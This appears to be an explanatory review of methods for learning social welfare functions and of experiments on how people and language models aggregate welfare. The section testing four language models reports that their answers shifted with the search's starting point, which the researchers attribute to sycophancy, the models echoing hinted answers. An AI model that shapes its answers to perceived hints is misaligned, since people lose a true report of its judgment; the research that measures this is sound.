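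The even alternative makes the answers easy to interpret. If both rosters are uneven, the preferred one can change more than once as p rises. For example, (10, 2, 2) and (8, 5, 1) have the same sum, 14, and the same product, 40, so they tie at both p = 1 and p = 0. The first roster is preferred when p is below 0 or above 1, and the second when p is between 0 and 1. Someone who picks (10, 2, 2) may therefore care a great deal about the worst-off nurse or may favour inequality.

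The hospital would also misread Priya if it were wrong about her weights. If she gave Maria half the total weight and the other two a quarter each, the threshold for (9, 4, 1) would fall from 1/2 to about −0.14. She could then pick that roster while giving the worst-off more priority than the Nash rule does. The hospital could check her weights by asking her to compare (9, 4, 1) with (1, 4, 9), which swaps Maria and Yusuf. If she prefers the first, she gives Maria more weight than Yusuf, whatever the exponent. If she is indifferent, she weights them equally.

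### Learning from judgments already made

Past decisions rarely come in this convenient form. Pardeshi and colleagues give the example of American health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic, who opened and closed schools, gyms and restaurants, with different effects on different people. If the officials were trying to maximise some welfare function, a learner might recover it from those choices. The learner would have to work with whatever decisions the officials made, and would need the utilities of the options they rejected as well as those they chose.

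Their first version of the problem uses stated welfare values. The decision maker scores each policy on the same scale as the utilities, and the score is the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. If Priya says that (9, 4, 1) is worth 2.68 and the hospital knows her weights, only p = −0.5 fits. Because real scores contain errors, the learner picks the exponent that minimises the average squared gap between predicted and stated scores. With known weights, the number of scores it needs grows with the spread of the utilities but not with the size of the group, since there is still only one number to find. However, few managers could produce a figure like 2.68 with any confidence.

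Comparisons are easier for the decision maker, but each one provides less information. Pardeshi and colleagues show that, for d people, the number of comparisons a learner needs grows as log d if it knows the weights and as d log d if it doesn't.

The first result comes from counting the patterns of answers that different values of p can produce. With d people, the answer to any one question can flip at most 2d − 1 times as p moves from one end of its range to the other. A list of m questions can therefore produce at most (2d − 1)m + 1 patterns, whereas m answers could form 2^m patterns. For three nurses and five questions, at most 26 of the 32 possible patterns fit some exponent, so with five or more questions, some sets of answers would contradict every power mean with those weights. Doubling the number of people roughly doubles this maximum, and 2^m exceeds it again after one or two more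 questions. The number of questions needed therefore grows with the logarithm of d. Pardeshi and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, which surprised them because p is still the only unknown.

If the weights are unknown, the learner must find d − 1 more numbers. At any fixed exponent p, each answer restricts the weights to one side of a flat boundary, and a learner with d − 1 adjustable numbers can fit nearly d arbitrary answers. Searching over p too adds the logarithmic factor. For 18 people, the published upper limits on how many arbitrary answers a power mean can fit are about 10 with known weights and about 608 with unknown weights.

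These growth rates are more useful than the guarantees. For three nurses with known weights, the published formula requires about two million comparisons to guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, an accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best attainable. The hospital learned far more from Priya's three answers than this number suggests, because it chose the questions well and she made no mistakes.

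The guarantee also concerns prediction. A learner that meets it will get new comparisons right about as often as the best power mean would, provided they come from the same source as the comparisons it learned from, but it may still have the wrong exponent. If a manager's records contain only choices in which one roster was better for everybody, every exponent fits them equally well, so the records don't show what the manager would do when each roster is better for some people and worse for others.

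### Mistakes and close calls

Pardeshi and colleagues consider two models of error in comparisons. In the simpler one, every answer has the same probability ρ of being wrong, and the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². This factor is about 1.6 at an error rate of 10 per cent, 4 at 25 per cent, and 25 at 40 per cent. At 50 per cent, the answers contain no information.

People are more likely to err when the options are close, which the second model, logistic noise, takes into account. The probability of choosing roster u over roster v is

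P = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(log M(u) − log M(v))))

where M is the power mean and τ measures how consistent the person is. At τ = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as τ rises, the person almost always picks the roster with the higher score.

Under this model, thresholds are an unreliable way to narrow down p. At τ = 10, a value that Pardeshi and colleagues use in some of their simulations, Priya would give the three answers in the table 98, 69 and 55 per cent of the time, and would get all three right in only 37 per cent of interviews. The thresholds for (8, 4, 2) and (6, 4, 3) are equally far from her exponent, but the question about (6, 4, 3) is harder because the inequality is so mild that she barely prefers that roster to (4, 4, 4).

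Questions with larger gains and losses require fewer answers. Roster (10, 4, 2.5) also ties with (4, 4, 4) at p = −1, but more is at stake, and Priya would choose it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for (6, 4, 3). If her errors are independent, the hospital needs a little over 20 such answers for the majority to be right with 95 per cent probability, compared with about 300 for (6, 4, 3). An interviewer should therefore prefer high-stakes questions, even when milder ones have the same threshold.

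A learner can estimate τ together with the exponent and the weights. A very low estimate of τ may mean that the person is guessing, misunderstands the question or does not follow a power mean.

### A test with a planted welfare function

Finding the best exponent, p, by computer is difficult because the fit does not improve steadily as p approaches the best value. Pardeshi and colleagues show a pair of policies for six people in which the preferred policy changes five times as p rises. When they alter one policy slightly, the preferred policy changes only three times. Only exponents above 6 fit the answers to both comparisons, but a method that moves p in small steps can get stuck between 3 and 4.

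They therefore use a grid search, which tries every exponent from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1. For each of the 71 exponents, the algorithm fits the weights by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. It starts from equal weights and also from points where one person has almost all the weight, and keeps the best result overall. The full search takes about half an hour on one graphics processor. The search can't return an exponent below −3.5, so at best it would place a strict egalitarian at the edge of the grid.

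Pardeshi and colleagues tested the algorithm on realistic utilities, which an earlier project had estimated for 18 stakeholders in a food-donation service. They made up the welfare function by choosing an exponent and random weights. They then used it to generate scores and comparisons, added noise, and checked whether the algorithm could recover the exponent and weights. The test can show that the algorithm works when a decision maker follows a power mean, but it is no evidence that the charity or any of the 18 stakeholders follows one.

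With stated welfare values, the true exponent was set to 2.72, which rewards inequality when applied to utilities. The algorithm's estimates of the exponent and weights approached the true values as the data grew and the noise fell. With comparisons, the true exponent was set to −1.62. The learned weights improved with more data, and with enough data the learned function predicted choices well, but the estimates of the exponent varied more. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing a negative exponent affects the fit less, and they recovered the exponent more consistently when they set it to 1.62 instead. This difficulty matters for studying fairness because negative exponents give the most priority to the worst-off.

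In separate simulations with artificial utilities, noise left only 71 per cent of the training comparisons with the correct answer on average. When the weights were known, the learned functions still predicted more than 93 per cent of error-free comparisons correctly on average, regardless of the number of people. Accuracy fell as the group grew if the weights were unknown, as expected from the theory.

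The method treats the utilities as exact, but in practice somebody has to estimate them, and errors in those estimates could be mistaken for a different exponent. Pardeshi and colleagues leave this problem to further work. They also warn that the algorithm could require too much computation for a population of 100 million, although a government could reduce the number of weights by assigning them to groups instead of individuals.

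### Choosing the next question

If the hospital can interview the decision maker, it can use each answer to choose the next question. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for harms when the weights are known. Cousins showed that fair exponents for harms range from 1, the utilitarian rule, to plus infinity, the egalitarian rule.

Their method narrows an interval that must contain the exponent. Each question has a threshold that splits the interval, and the answer rules out one part. Suppose (9, 4, 1) now stands for the hours of sleep that three nurses lose, and under the alternative each nurse loses 5.72 hours. The two options tie at p = 2, so someone who prefers the even split has an exponent above 2.

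Splitting the interval in the middle requires a measure of distance between rules, and subtracting one exponent from another is a poor one. The step from 1 to 2 changes many decisions, while the step from 1,001 to 1,002 changes almost none, and no finite number of equal steps ever reaches infinity. Becquey and colleagues instead measure the largest gap between the scores that two rules can give the same outcome. With harms between 0 and 1, the gap is greatest when some people suffer the full harm and the others none. For exponents p and q, with p the larger, the distance is

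Δ(p, q) = the largest value of w^(1/p) − w^(1/q)

where w can be the combined weight of any set of people. For three equally weighted nurses, the distance from 1 to 2 is 0.24, the distance from 10 to infinity is only 0.10, and the whole range from 1 to infinity spans 0.67.

These distances do not always add up along the range, since the worst-case outcome for one stretch can differ from that for the next. Becquey and colleagues therefore use a slightly larger measure, Δ↑, that does add up, so that a question can split the remaining distance exactly in half. To find a rule within ε of the true one, the method needs at most

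log₂(Δ↑ / 2ε)

questions, rounded up, and they prove that no method can do much better. For the three nurses, the two measures coincide, and at ε = 0.0001 the formula gives 12 questions. Making the answer twice as precise costs one more question. With a large number of equally weighted groups, the requirement grows as the logarithm of log(p/q)/ε, where p and q are now the ends of the starting interval, so even an enormous range of exponents adds few questions.

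A few comparisons are enough only when the weights are known. For rules that add up d weighted quantities, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that any method relying on pairwise comparisons must, in the worst case, ask a number of questions that grows at least as fast as d log(1/ε), even if it chooses each question based on earlier answers. Halving the error ε then adds a number of questions proportional to d. A hospital with three nurses could ask this many questions, but a national health service that wanted a separate weight for every patient could not.

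### A test on four language models

Becquey and colleagues tested their method on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, all of which were about a year old or more when the results appeared. They presented social dilemmas such as the allocation of disaster relief, described the harm each option would cause each group, and asked the model to choose. They varied the group weights between runs and set the models to always give their most probable answer. They ran 100 experiments from each starting point, p = 1 and p = infinity. The search reached its target precision in 10 questions or fewer on average and never took more than 25.

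The answers depended on where the search began. In the disaster scenario, all four models came out as approximately utilitarian when the search started at p = 1, and they tended to be more egalitarian when it started at infinity. Becquey and colleagues suggest this is due to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give the answers the user seems to want. The first dilemmas resemble the starting rule, and a model may treat them as a hint. Becquey and colleagues propose opening with a set of random dilemmas to weaken this effect.

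They had expected each model to follow a consistent rule and different models to follow similar ones. They reject the hypothesis that models follow similar rules, since Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, for example, were more utilitarian in the disaster scenario than Llama 4. The dependence on the starting point also counts against the hypothesis that each model is consistent, and it makes the differences between models hard to interpret, because some could come from how easily each model follows a hint.

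Quick convergence is weak evidence that a model has a stable rule, because this kind of search always converges. Random answers would also produce a precise exponent after a dozen or so questions. The method discards part of the range after each answer and never returns to it, so an early mistake is permanent. Repeating the interview does not help when a model always gives the same answer to the same question. Starting from both ends, as Becquey and colleagues did, is a good check, and the gap between the two results is a better measure of uncertainty than the target precision of 0.0001. Fitting a consistency parameter like τ and occasionally returning to excluded ranges would also help.

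Their paper, a three-page extended abstract, reports no test with people. People may take the first dilemmas as a hint, and unlike the models in this test, they get tired and change their answers. The efficiency result assumes a respondent who does none of these things.

### The same answers from two different rules

Even perfectly consistent answers cannot show whether someone gives priority to the worst-off or measures welfare on a different scale, and more questions of the same kind would not help. Suppose that Omar, another ward manager, gives answers that all match a power mean with p = 1/2. He may accept the nurses' utilities at face value and give some priority to the worst-off. Or he may be a utilitarian who measures each nurse's welfare as the square root of her utility u and adds up the results, because he thinks a nurse at 9 is only three times as well off as a nurse at 1.

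On either account, Omar compares √9 + √4 + √1 = 6 with √4 + √4 + √4 = 6 and finds rosters A and B equally good. The two accounts imply the same sums for every roster, so they agree on every comparison the hospital could ask about. His answers therefore reveal how he ranks lists of utilities, but not how much of that ranking comes from his view of each nurse's welfare and how much from his view of fairness.

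The same ambiguity affects other exponents. Applying an exponent of p to u gives the same ranking as applying 2p to √u, so Priya's −0.5 would be −1 if the hospital had recorded the square roots. A Nash decision maker gives the same answers as a utilitarian who measures welfare as the logarithm of u. The egalitarian rule is an exception because rescaling utilities without changing their order cannot change who is worst off.

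Moving the zero point also changes the recovered exponent. If the hospital adds 10 to every utility, rosters A and B become (19, 14, 11) and (14, 14, 14), and their threshold moves from 1/2 to about −0.87. Someone who preferred B would then seem to give the worst-off far more priority, even though the rosters and the choice were the same. A table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) allows the full range of exponents only for utilities on a ratio scale, which fixes the zero. A recovered exponent is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale used to measure the utilities.

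If the hospital uses Omar's rule only to choose between rosters on the original scale, it doesn't matter which account is correct, because both recommend the same rosters. It matters when the hospital applies the rule elsewhere. Suppose it wants to allocate pain treatment, and clinicians have already adjusted their scale so that every point represents the same gain in welfare. The options are (9, 1) and (4.5, 4.5). If Omar is a utilitarian who thought the roster scale was curved, he would add the scores, get 10 and 9, and choose the uneven option. If he gives priority to the worst-off, he would add the square roots, get √9 + √1 = 4 and 2√4.5 ≈ 4.24, and choose the even one. Choosing the wrong account does the most damage in uses like the one Pardeshi and colleagues suggest, where learned welfare functions are used to imitate successful decision makers in other domains.

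Economists have long faced this problem with income. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) note that when people favour giving money to the poor, economists typically attribute this to the diminishing value of money and still treat the underlying welfare function as utilitarian. To avoid this ambiguity, they asked 2,068 British adults how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different levels on a scale of 0 to 10. With the importance of the step from 2 to 3 fixed at 100, the median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49. Across all the steps, the answers implied an inequality aversion of 0.48, which corresponds to p = 0.52, so the public's welfare function is close to a sum of the square roots of people's life satisfaction.

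Layard and Oparina interpret this as a view about fairness. Their interpretation requires every point of life satisfaction to represent the same amount of welfare. In support, they cite findings that people's answers are about equally repeatable at all points on the scale, and that answers on a continuous scale resemble those on a numbered one. But even if people space their answers equally, each step may not add the same amount of welfare. A utilitarian who thinks that going from 2 to 3 transforms a life, while going from 9 to 10 is barely noticeable, could give the same answers in order to maximize total welfare.

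### Data that could separate them

To distinguish the two accounts, the hospital needs evidence about how much outcomes are worth to a single person, which doesn't involve distribution. It could ask Omar whether going from 1 to 4 improves a nurse's life as much as going from 4 to 9. If he measures welfare by the square root, both changes are worth 1 and he will say yes. If he measures it by the scale itself, the changes are worth 3 and 5, and he will say no.

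A more indirect test uses gambles. The hospital could ask Omar what guaranteed utility he would find as good as an even chance of 9 or 1 for himself. It could then ask him what utility, if two nurses both had it, would be as good as one nurse having 9 and the other 1. If his attitude to risk reflects only how much each outcome is worth to him, comparing his two answers distinguishes the accounts.

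| As good as his own even chance of 9 or 1 | As good as 9 for one nurse and 1 for the other | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 each | welfare is √u, utilitarian rule |
| 5 | 4 each | welfare is u, power mean with p = 1/2 |
| 4 | 3 each | welfare is √u, Nash rule |

*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) reports data of this kind from 300 British adults. The researchers described five lives, ranging from one with close family and a job the person loves to one with serious illness and constant loneliness. In some questions, participants chose between a certain life and a medical gamble that could leave them better or worse off. In others, they acted as policymakers and chose between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that made some people better off and others worse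 off. The policy would affect them too, but they did not know whether they would gain or lose.

Participants' answers about their own lives differed from their answers about society. The two should have matched if participants were utilitarians whose utilities explained all their caution. Excluding gambles that involved death, the median participant weighted a loss 2.2 times as heavily as an equal gain in their own life, and 4.0 times as heavily when choosing for society. Of all participants, 73 per cent were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. Curved utility appears to explain part of people's aversion to inequality, and an aggregation rule that favours the worst-off appears to explain some of the rest.

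Other explanations are possible. People may be more careful with other people's lives than with their own, as Cooper and colleagues acknowledge. The personal questions always came first and had a medical setting, and the policy questions kept some personal risk because participants would live under the policy they chose. People also tend to exaggerate small probabilities, and correcting for this weakened both kinds of aversion, although the overall pattern was similar. Caution about gambles need not reflect welfare at all, because someone may dislike risk for its own sake. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier work by Peasgood and colleagues that avoided probabilities by asking people to trade length of life against life satisfaction, and found a milder curve.

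Both halves of the comparison must also use similar questions, because the format alone can change the result. Layard and Oparina compare their results with those of Cooper and colleagues by fixing the value of raising someone from 2 to 4 at 100. Raising someone from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 in their own survey, but only between about 2 and 12 in the gambles. Research on income shows a similar gap. Questions about transferring money from a richer person to a poorer one usually yield exponents between 0.5 and 0.9, while choices between whole societies yield exponents from 0 to below −2. If the hospital used ratings to measure Omar's view of welfare and gambles to measure his view of fairness, it could mistake a difference between methods for a moral principle.

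*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) suggests one reason for such differences. The usual "leaky bucket" question asks whether people would accept a transfer that is partly wasted, and people who dislike losses may reject it because of the waste. The paper proposes a thought experiment about a protected level of income, in which the most noticeable loss falls on a person whom society sacrifices, so the same dislike of losses favours equality. It conjectures that this version produces higher estimates of inequality aversion and recommends that surveys ask both questions.

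Misunderstanding can also bias the estimated exponent towards 1, the utilitarian value. In Layard and Oparina's survey, 21 per cent of respondents reported that the questions made no sense to them at all. People who struggled tended to give every step the same importance, and the estimate for the group that understood least was p = 1.10, compared with 0.39 for those who said the questions made complete sense. A developer who fitted a power mean to the confused answers would therefore interpret them as utilitarian views.

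## Experiments on which aggregation rule people choose

Fitting a power mean to someone's answers assumes that the person follows one. Experimenters can avoid that assumption by asking people to choose between outcomes that well-known rules rank differently, or between the principles themselves, and counting the choices. Most participants reject the largest total when it leaves someone much worse off than others, but what they prefer instead varies a great deal with the question.

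### The largest sum against the largest product

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the utilitarian rule with the Nash rule. Participants imagined advising a local health department and chose the "best compromise" from three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. Depending on the scenario, the benefits were days cut from the wait for an appointment, minutes cut from the journey, dollars cut from the cost of a visit, or years added to life. In one scenario, the proposals saved the groups (51, 1, 1), (1, 101, 101) and (51, 51, 51) dollars per visit. The utilitarian rule picks the second proposal, which has the largest sum (203, against 153 for the third), while the Nash rule picks the third, which has the largest product (132,651, against 10,201 for the second).

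In the main set of scenarios, called "focused", every outcome was 1, 51 or 101. The two rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 such scenarios (0.8 per cent). Moore and colleagues sampled 18 of those 162, and 16 in which the rules agreed. They showed the figures with a bar chart whose area represents the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represents the product, both charts, or neither, with 102 participants in each condition. A participant who guessed would pick any given proposal 33 per cent of the time.

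| Visual aid | Rules disagree: chose the Nash proposal | Rules disagree: chose the utilitarian proposal | Rules disagree: chose neither | Rules agree: chose the shared proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| both | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |
| none | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |

Participants who saw the area chart chose the Nash proposal more often than anyone else, even though that chart displays the quantity the utilitarian rule maximises, so the charts probably did not create the preference. Many people seem to have struggled without a chart. Only 42 per cent found the proposal that both rules favoured, and 29 per cent of answers in cases where the rules disagreed fit neither rule. Moore and colleagues recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, and the sample consisted of careful readers, since only 646 of 3,239 passed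 a qualification task about reading charts.

These choices are strong evidence against adding up the figures, but much weaker evidence for multiplying them. When every outcome is 1, 51 or 101, the two rules can have different outright winners only when one proposal gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, while another gives everyone 51. Every power mean with an exponent below about 0.53 ranks the even split higher, including the Nash rule, the egalitarian rule and the power mean with p = 1/2. A utilitarian who values each saving at its square root would also choose the even split, since √101 + √101 + √1 is about 21.1 and 3√51 is about 21.4.

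Moore and colleagues also report that participants strongly preferred the Nash rule's proposals to the egalitarian rule's. Little of that evidence can come from the focused scenarios, because the two rules never have different outright winners there. A proposal that leaves any group with 1 has a product of at most 10,201, while one that gives every group 51 or more has a product of at least 132,651. The evidence must come from cases where proposals tie under the egalitarian rule, or from a second set of scenarios with outcomes drawn at random from 1 to 101. Participants saw that second set without charts, the condition in which their answers were noisiest, and again favoured the Nash rule over the utilitarian one.

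Another rival keeps the sum but subtracts a penalty for inequality. It scores a proposal as

(1 − α) × weighted total − α × average gap between groups

where α sets the size of the penalty. Participants preferred the Nash proposal wherever the two rules differed. But at α = 0.2 and α = 0.3 they never differed in these scenarios, so someone who adds up the benefits and dislikes large gaps would give the same answers as someone who multiplies.

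Moore and colleagues apply the Nash rule to gains over the status quo, which suits their account of the rule as a model of bargaining. If each group already expected 50 more years of life, the two leading proposals would leave the groups with (51, 151, 151) and (101, 101, 101) years. The product of these totals is higher for the uneven proposal, at 1,162,851 against 1,030,301. A participant who chose the even split would therefore be following the Nash rule as applied to gains, but violating it as applied to total remaining years.

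The word "compromise" may also have favored the even split. A proposal that gives one group almost nothing isn't a compromise in the ordinary sense, even if it is the best policy. The version of the instructions for language models also said that several parties might have to accept slightly less to "best balance the desires of the group". Asking which proposal would do the most good might have produced a different result.

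The two rules disagreed in about 17 per cent of the random scenarios, but less often in existing datasets. In the Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of dilemmas with lists of values for and against each action, they gave different verdicts in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5 per cent. In comparisons drawn from the Moral Machine, a worldwide survey about whom a self-driving car should save, they disagreed in 0.7 per cent. Moore and colleagues treat these figures as rough because they had to convert ratings into utilities, and the number of disagreements changes with the conversion.

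### Choosing without knowing one's own position

Participants who advise an imaginary health department have nothing to gain or lose. In another line of experiments, participants have a stake in the outcome but don't know what it is. The philosopher John Rawls argued that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He predicted that they would put the worst-off first, while Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise average welfare.

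Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested both predictions on groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for 34 of the groups. Participants learned about four principles: maximising the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, and the average with a limit on inequality. They practised with small payments, then discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. The principle they chose would determine their pay, but chance would decide which of five income classes each person joined.

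Twenty-three groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, two chose a limit on inequality, one chose the highest average, and one chose the highest minimum, which is Rawls's principle. Seven failed to agree. Across all versions of the experiment, 81 groups made a choice. About 78 per cent of them chose a guaranteed minimum, ten groups chose the highest average, and one chose the highest minimum.

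Even after agreeing on the principle, each group had to set the minimum, so much of the trade-off remained open. The minimums ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year. North American groups averaged between $10,000 and $11,500, while the Polish groups averaged almost $20,000.

The favourite principle, maximising average utility subject to a minimum for each person, is not a power mean. It ignores inequality once everyone reaches the minimum, and it can reverse a choice when one person falls slightly below, which breaks Cousins's condition against sudden jumps. For example, a ward manager who wants the highest average utility as long as every nurse has at least 3 would pick (12, 3, 3) over (5, 5, 5), and (3, 3, 3) over (9, 9, 2). A power mean with equal weights gives the first choice only if p is above about 0.2, and the second only if p is below about −2.6. No value of p fits both, so a program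 that searches only for p would infer the wrong rule and might classify the manager's answers as inconsistent.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) studied how a veil of ignorance affects the principles people choose for an AI assistant. In five online studies, 2,508 British residents did a tree-harvesting task. Each participant had one of four fields, some much richer in trees than others, and believed that three other people had the rest, though the other players were bots. The participant decided whether the assistant should collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players on the richer fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose behind the veil, before learning which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

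Participants behind the veil were more likely to favour the disadvantaged. In the first study, with 239 participants, their odds of doing so were 9.3 times those of participants who knew their position, but the confidence interval was wide (2.7 to 37.6). Two preregistered studies with about 890 participants each found odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2, which are better estimates of the effect's size. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise the share favouring the disadvantaged from, for example, 40 per cent to about 63 per cent.

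Weidinger and colleagues then assigned people new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. The answers are most informative for participants whose principle had helped them in the first round but would no longer do so. Among these participants in the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil kept that principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had chosen it knowing their position. Of those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, 29 per cent in the veil group and 33 per cent in the other group repeated their choice.

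Rawls's critics have suggested that people behind a veil are merely cautious about their own prospects. Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, and those behind the veil mentioned fairness more often. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5 per cent. But participants gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just decided to help the disadvantaged will naturally call the decision fair. The veil also had an effect (odds ratio 4.5) in a study where participants knew the other players were bots. Concern for other people cannot easily explain that result, although participants may have applied a habit of fairness even though no one else could benefit.

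### Language models given the same problems

Moore and colleagues also gave their scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written calculations. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the Nash proposal in 83 to 93 per cent of cases and the utilitarian proposal in none of 288 answers. This apparent commitment to the Nash rule disappeared when the rules agreed. GPT-4 then chose the proposal both rules favoured only 40 to 65 per cent of the time, and beat chance only when the prompt explained how to calculate the product. Claude 3 Opus behaved similarly. In the random scenarios, however, GPT-4 beat chance when the rules agreed, with or without that explanation. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and their developers have replaced them several times, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

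Deck and colleagues reran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents, which took turns speaking and then voted. Of 33 groups, 29 chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum and three failed to agree. Deck and colleagues conclude that AI groups are more uniform than human ones, but part of the difference comes from how the human experiment was run. All seven human groups that failed to agree were Polish, and the experimenters stopped their discussions after five minutes, whereas North American groups could keep talking. Among groups that reached a decision, 23 of 27 human and 29 of 30 AI groups chose the guaranteed minimum.

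The agents' choice also shifted with settings that have no equivalent in a human group. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to maximise the lowest income, compared with 4 of 33 with American models. When Deck and colleagues varied the language of the agents' personas, 30 of 34 groups chose the guaranteed minimum in English, 27 in Mandarin and 17 in Spanish, where another 15 failed to agree. These results describe a model in a particular set-up, as did the search for an exponent whose answer depended on its starting point. A developer who replaced stakeholders with such agents would influence the aggregation rule by choosing a model and a language.

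### Inequality aversion in health surveys

Health economists ask a narrower question: how much total health would people give up to reduce the gap between groups? They usually express the answer as the Atkinson parameter, ε, which sets the exponent of a power mean of people's health:

p = 1 − ε

so ε is 0 for the utilitarian rule, 1 for the Nash rule and infinite for the egalitarian rule.

In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) surveyed 965 American adults in March 2023. The questionnaire stated that the poorest fifth of the population could expect 58 years of healthy life and the richest fifth 72. Respondents then compared two government programmes in seven questions. Program A always gave the poorest fifth 3 more healthy years and the richest fifth 7. Program B always gave the richest fifth 3 more years, but its benefit to the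 poorest fell from 8 years in the first question to 2 in the last. The point at which a respondent switched from B to A determined ε.

The median respondent chose B when it gave the poorest 4 years, but switched to A when it gave them 3. The midpoint, 3.5 years, gives ε = 9.1, or p = −8.1. At that value, an extra year for the poorest fifth counts about seven times as much as one for the richest fifth. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, had found a median ε of 10.95 among 244 people in England, and a similar weight of six to seven.

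The exponent of −8.1 looks almost egalitarian because the unequal lifespans in the question are only 24 per cent apart. The Nash rule would count a year for the poorest only 1.24 times as much as a year for the richest, so a weight of seven requires a very high ε. With the nurses' utilities under roster A, 9 for Maria and 1 for Yusuf, the same ε would make a tiny gain for Yusuf worth roughly 500 million times an equal gain for Maria. The weight of seven therefore applies only to lifespans close to 58 and 72 years.

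The median also hides how divided the respondents were. Shimamoto and colleagues kept only the 440 people whose answers formed a consistent pattern.

| What the respondent gave priority to | Share of 440 | Exponent p |
|---|---|---|
| gains for the richest fifth | 32.7% | above 1 |
| the largest total | 1.4% | 1 |
| the poorest fifth, with some trade-off | 20.7% | about 0.35 to −8.1 |
| the poorest fifth only | 4.3% | minus infinity |
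| a smaller gap, even if nobody gains | 40.9% | none |

Almost three-quarters of these people fall outside the range that the fairness conditions allow. Those who favoured the richest have exponents above 1, which reward inequality. Those who wanted the smaller gap chose B even when it gave the richest fifth four fewer years and the poorest nothing extra. Most of them also chose B in the last question, where it was worse for both groups, and no power mean ranks such an outcome first.

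Some of the 440 may sincerely hold these views, but 132 chose A in all seven questions and 154 chose B in all seven, so 65 per cent could simply have pressed the same button each time. The other 525 respondents gave answers that fit none of the researchers' categories, even though Shimamoto and colleagues showed everyone a three-minute explanatory video and removed the fastest respondents. Extreme answers are common in this kind of research. According to *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, surveys using one standard set of trade-off questions typically find that many respondents, sometimes a majority, give reducing inequality absolute priority over total health.

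A developer who adopted the median would therefore have a rule that few respondents chose, since only 35 of the 440 switched at the median point. Shimamoto and colleagues found medians in Britain and Japan similar to the American one, but more Americans at both extremes. Estimates can also vary widely within one country. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* reviews 15 British studies, of which eight found aversion to inequality, two found none and five had mixed results. The weights it reports for the less healthy group range from 1, meaning no priority, to 166.

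### Why the answers differ

The experiments differ in so many ways at once that no single comparison isolates a cause.

| Experiment | Alternatives | Respondent's stake | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | three proposals with stated benefits | none | an even split over a larger total |
| Frohlich and Oppenheimer | four principles for incomes | own pay, position unknown | highest average above a minimum |
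| Weidinger and colleagues, behind the veil | two principles for an AI assistant | own bonus, position unknown | help the most disadvantaged |
| Shimamoto and colleagues | two programmes with changing benefits | none directly | a smaller gap, even at a cost to all |

The results differ most between the two veil experiments. Only one of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's 81 groups put the lowest income first, whereas most of Weidinger and colleagues' participants behind the veil put the most disadvantaged first. The rules participants could choose from may explain much of this difference. In the income experiment, someone who wanted a decent minimum and then a high average could choose exactly that. In the harvesting task, the same person had to choose between helping the disadvantaged and maximising the total, and might well have chosen to help the disadvantaged because it was the closest option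 to a guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles of this kind.

The experiments also differed in what people were sharing. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students often worried that a high minimum would weaken the incentive to work. An AI assistant that picks trees for someone takes nothing from anyone else's harvest, so when it helps the disadvantaged, the other players lose only the help they might have received.

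In health surveys, people seem to care about who is already worse off as well as about the size of the benefit. The median respondent would choose programme B, which adds 4 years for the poorest and 3 for the richest, over programme A, which adds 3 and 7, even though A adds 3 more years in total. A rule based only on the gains that treats both groups alike gives no reason to choose B, because the smaller gain is 3 years under either programme and the larger gain is 7 years under A but only 4 under B. B makes sense only to someone who also considers the 14-year gap that existed before either programme. Moore and colleagues gave no starting levels, so their participants could not show this concern.

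It is less clear whether people's choices depend on which good is being distributed. Layard and Oparina asked about life satisfaction and found that the British public counts a one-point gain near the bottom of the scale about twice as much as one near the top, far less than the sevenfold weight for health. People may think that healthy years are a more basic entitlement than satisfaction. But the health questions also described the groups as rich and poor, so some respondents may have been objecting to wealth and privilege. In the British review, one study that described the groups neutrally implied a weight of about 3 to 4 on the less healthy, compared with about 7 in Robson and colleagues' survey. That is consistent with the second explanation, though another study that mentioned social class found no aversion to inequality.

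Weidinger and colleagues provide clearer evidence on personal stakes because they randomly assigned whether people knew their own position. Knowing it made people less willing to help the disadvantaged. Self-interest does not seem to explain the American health results, since Shimamoto and colleagues found little relation between respondents' views and their income, age or education.

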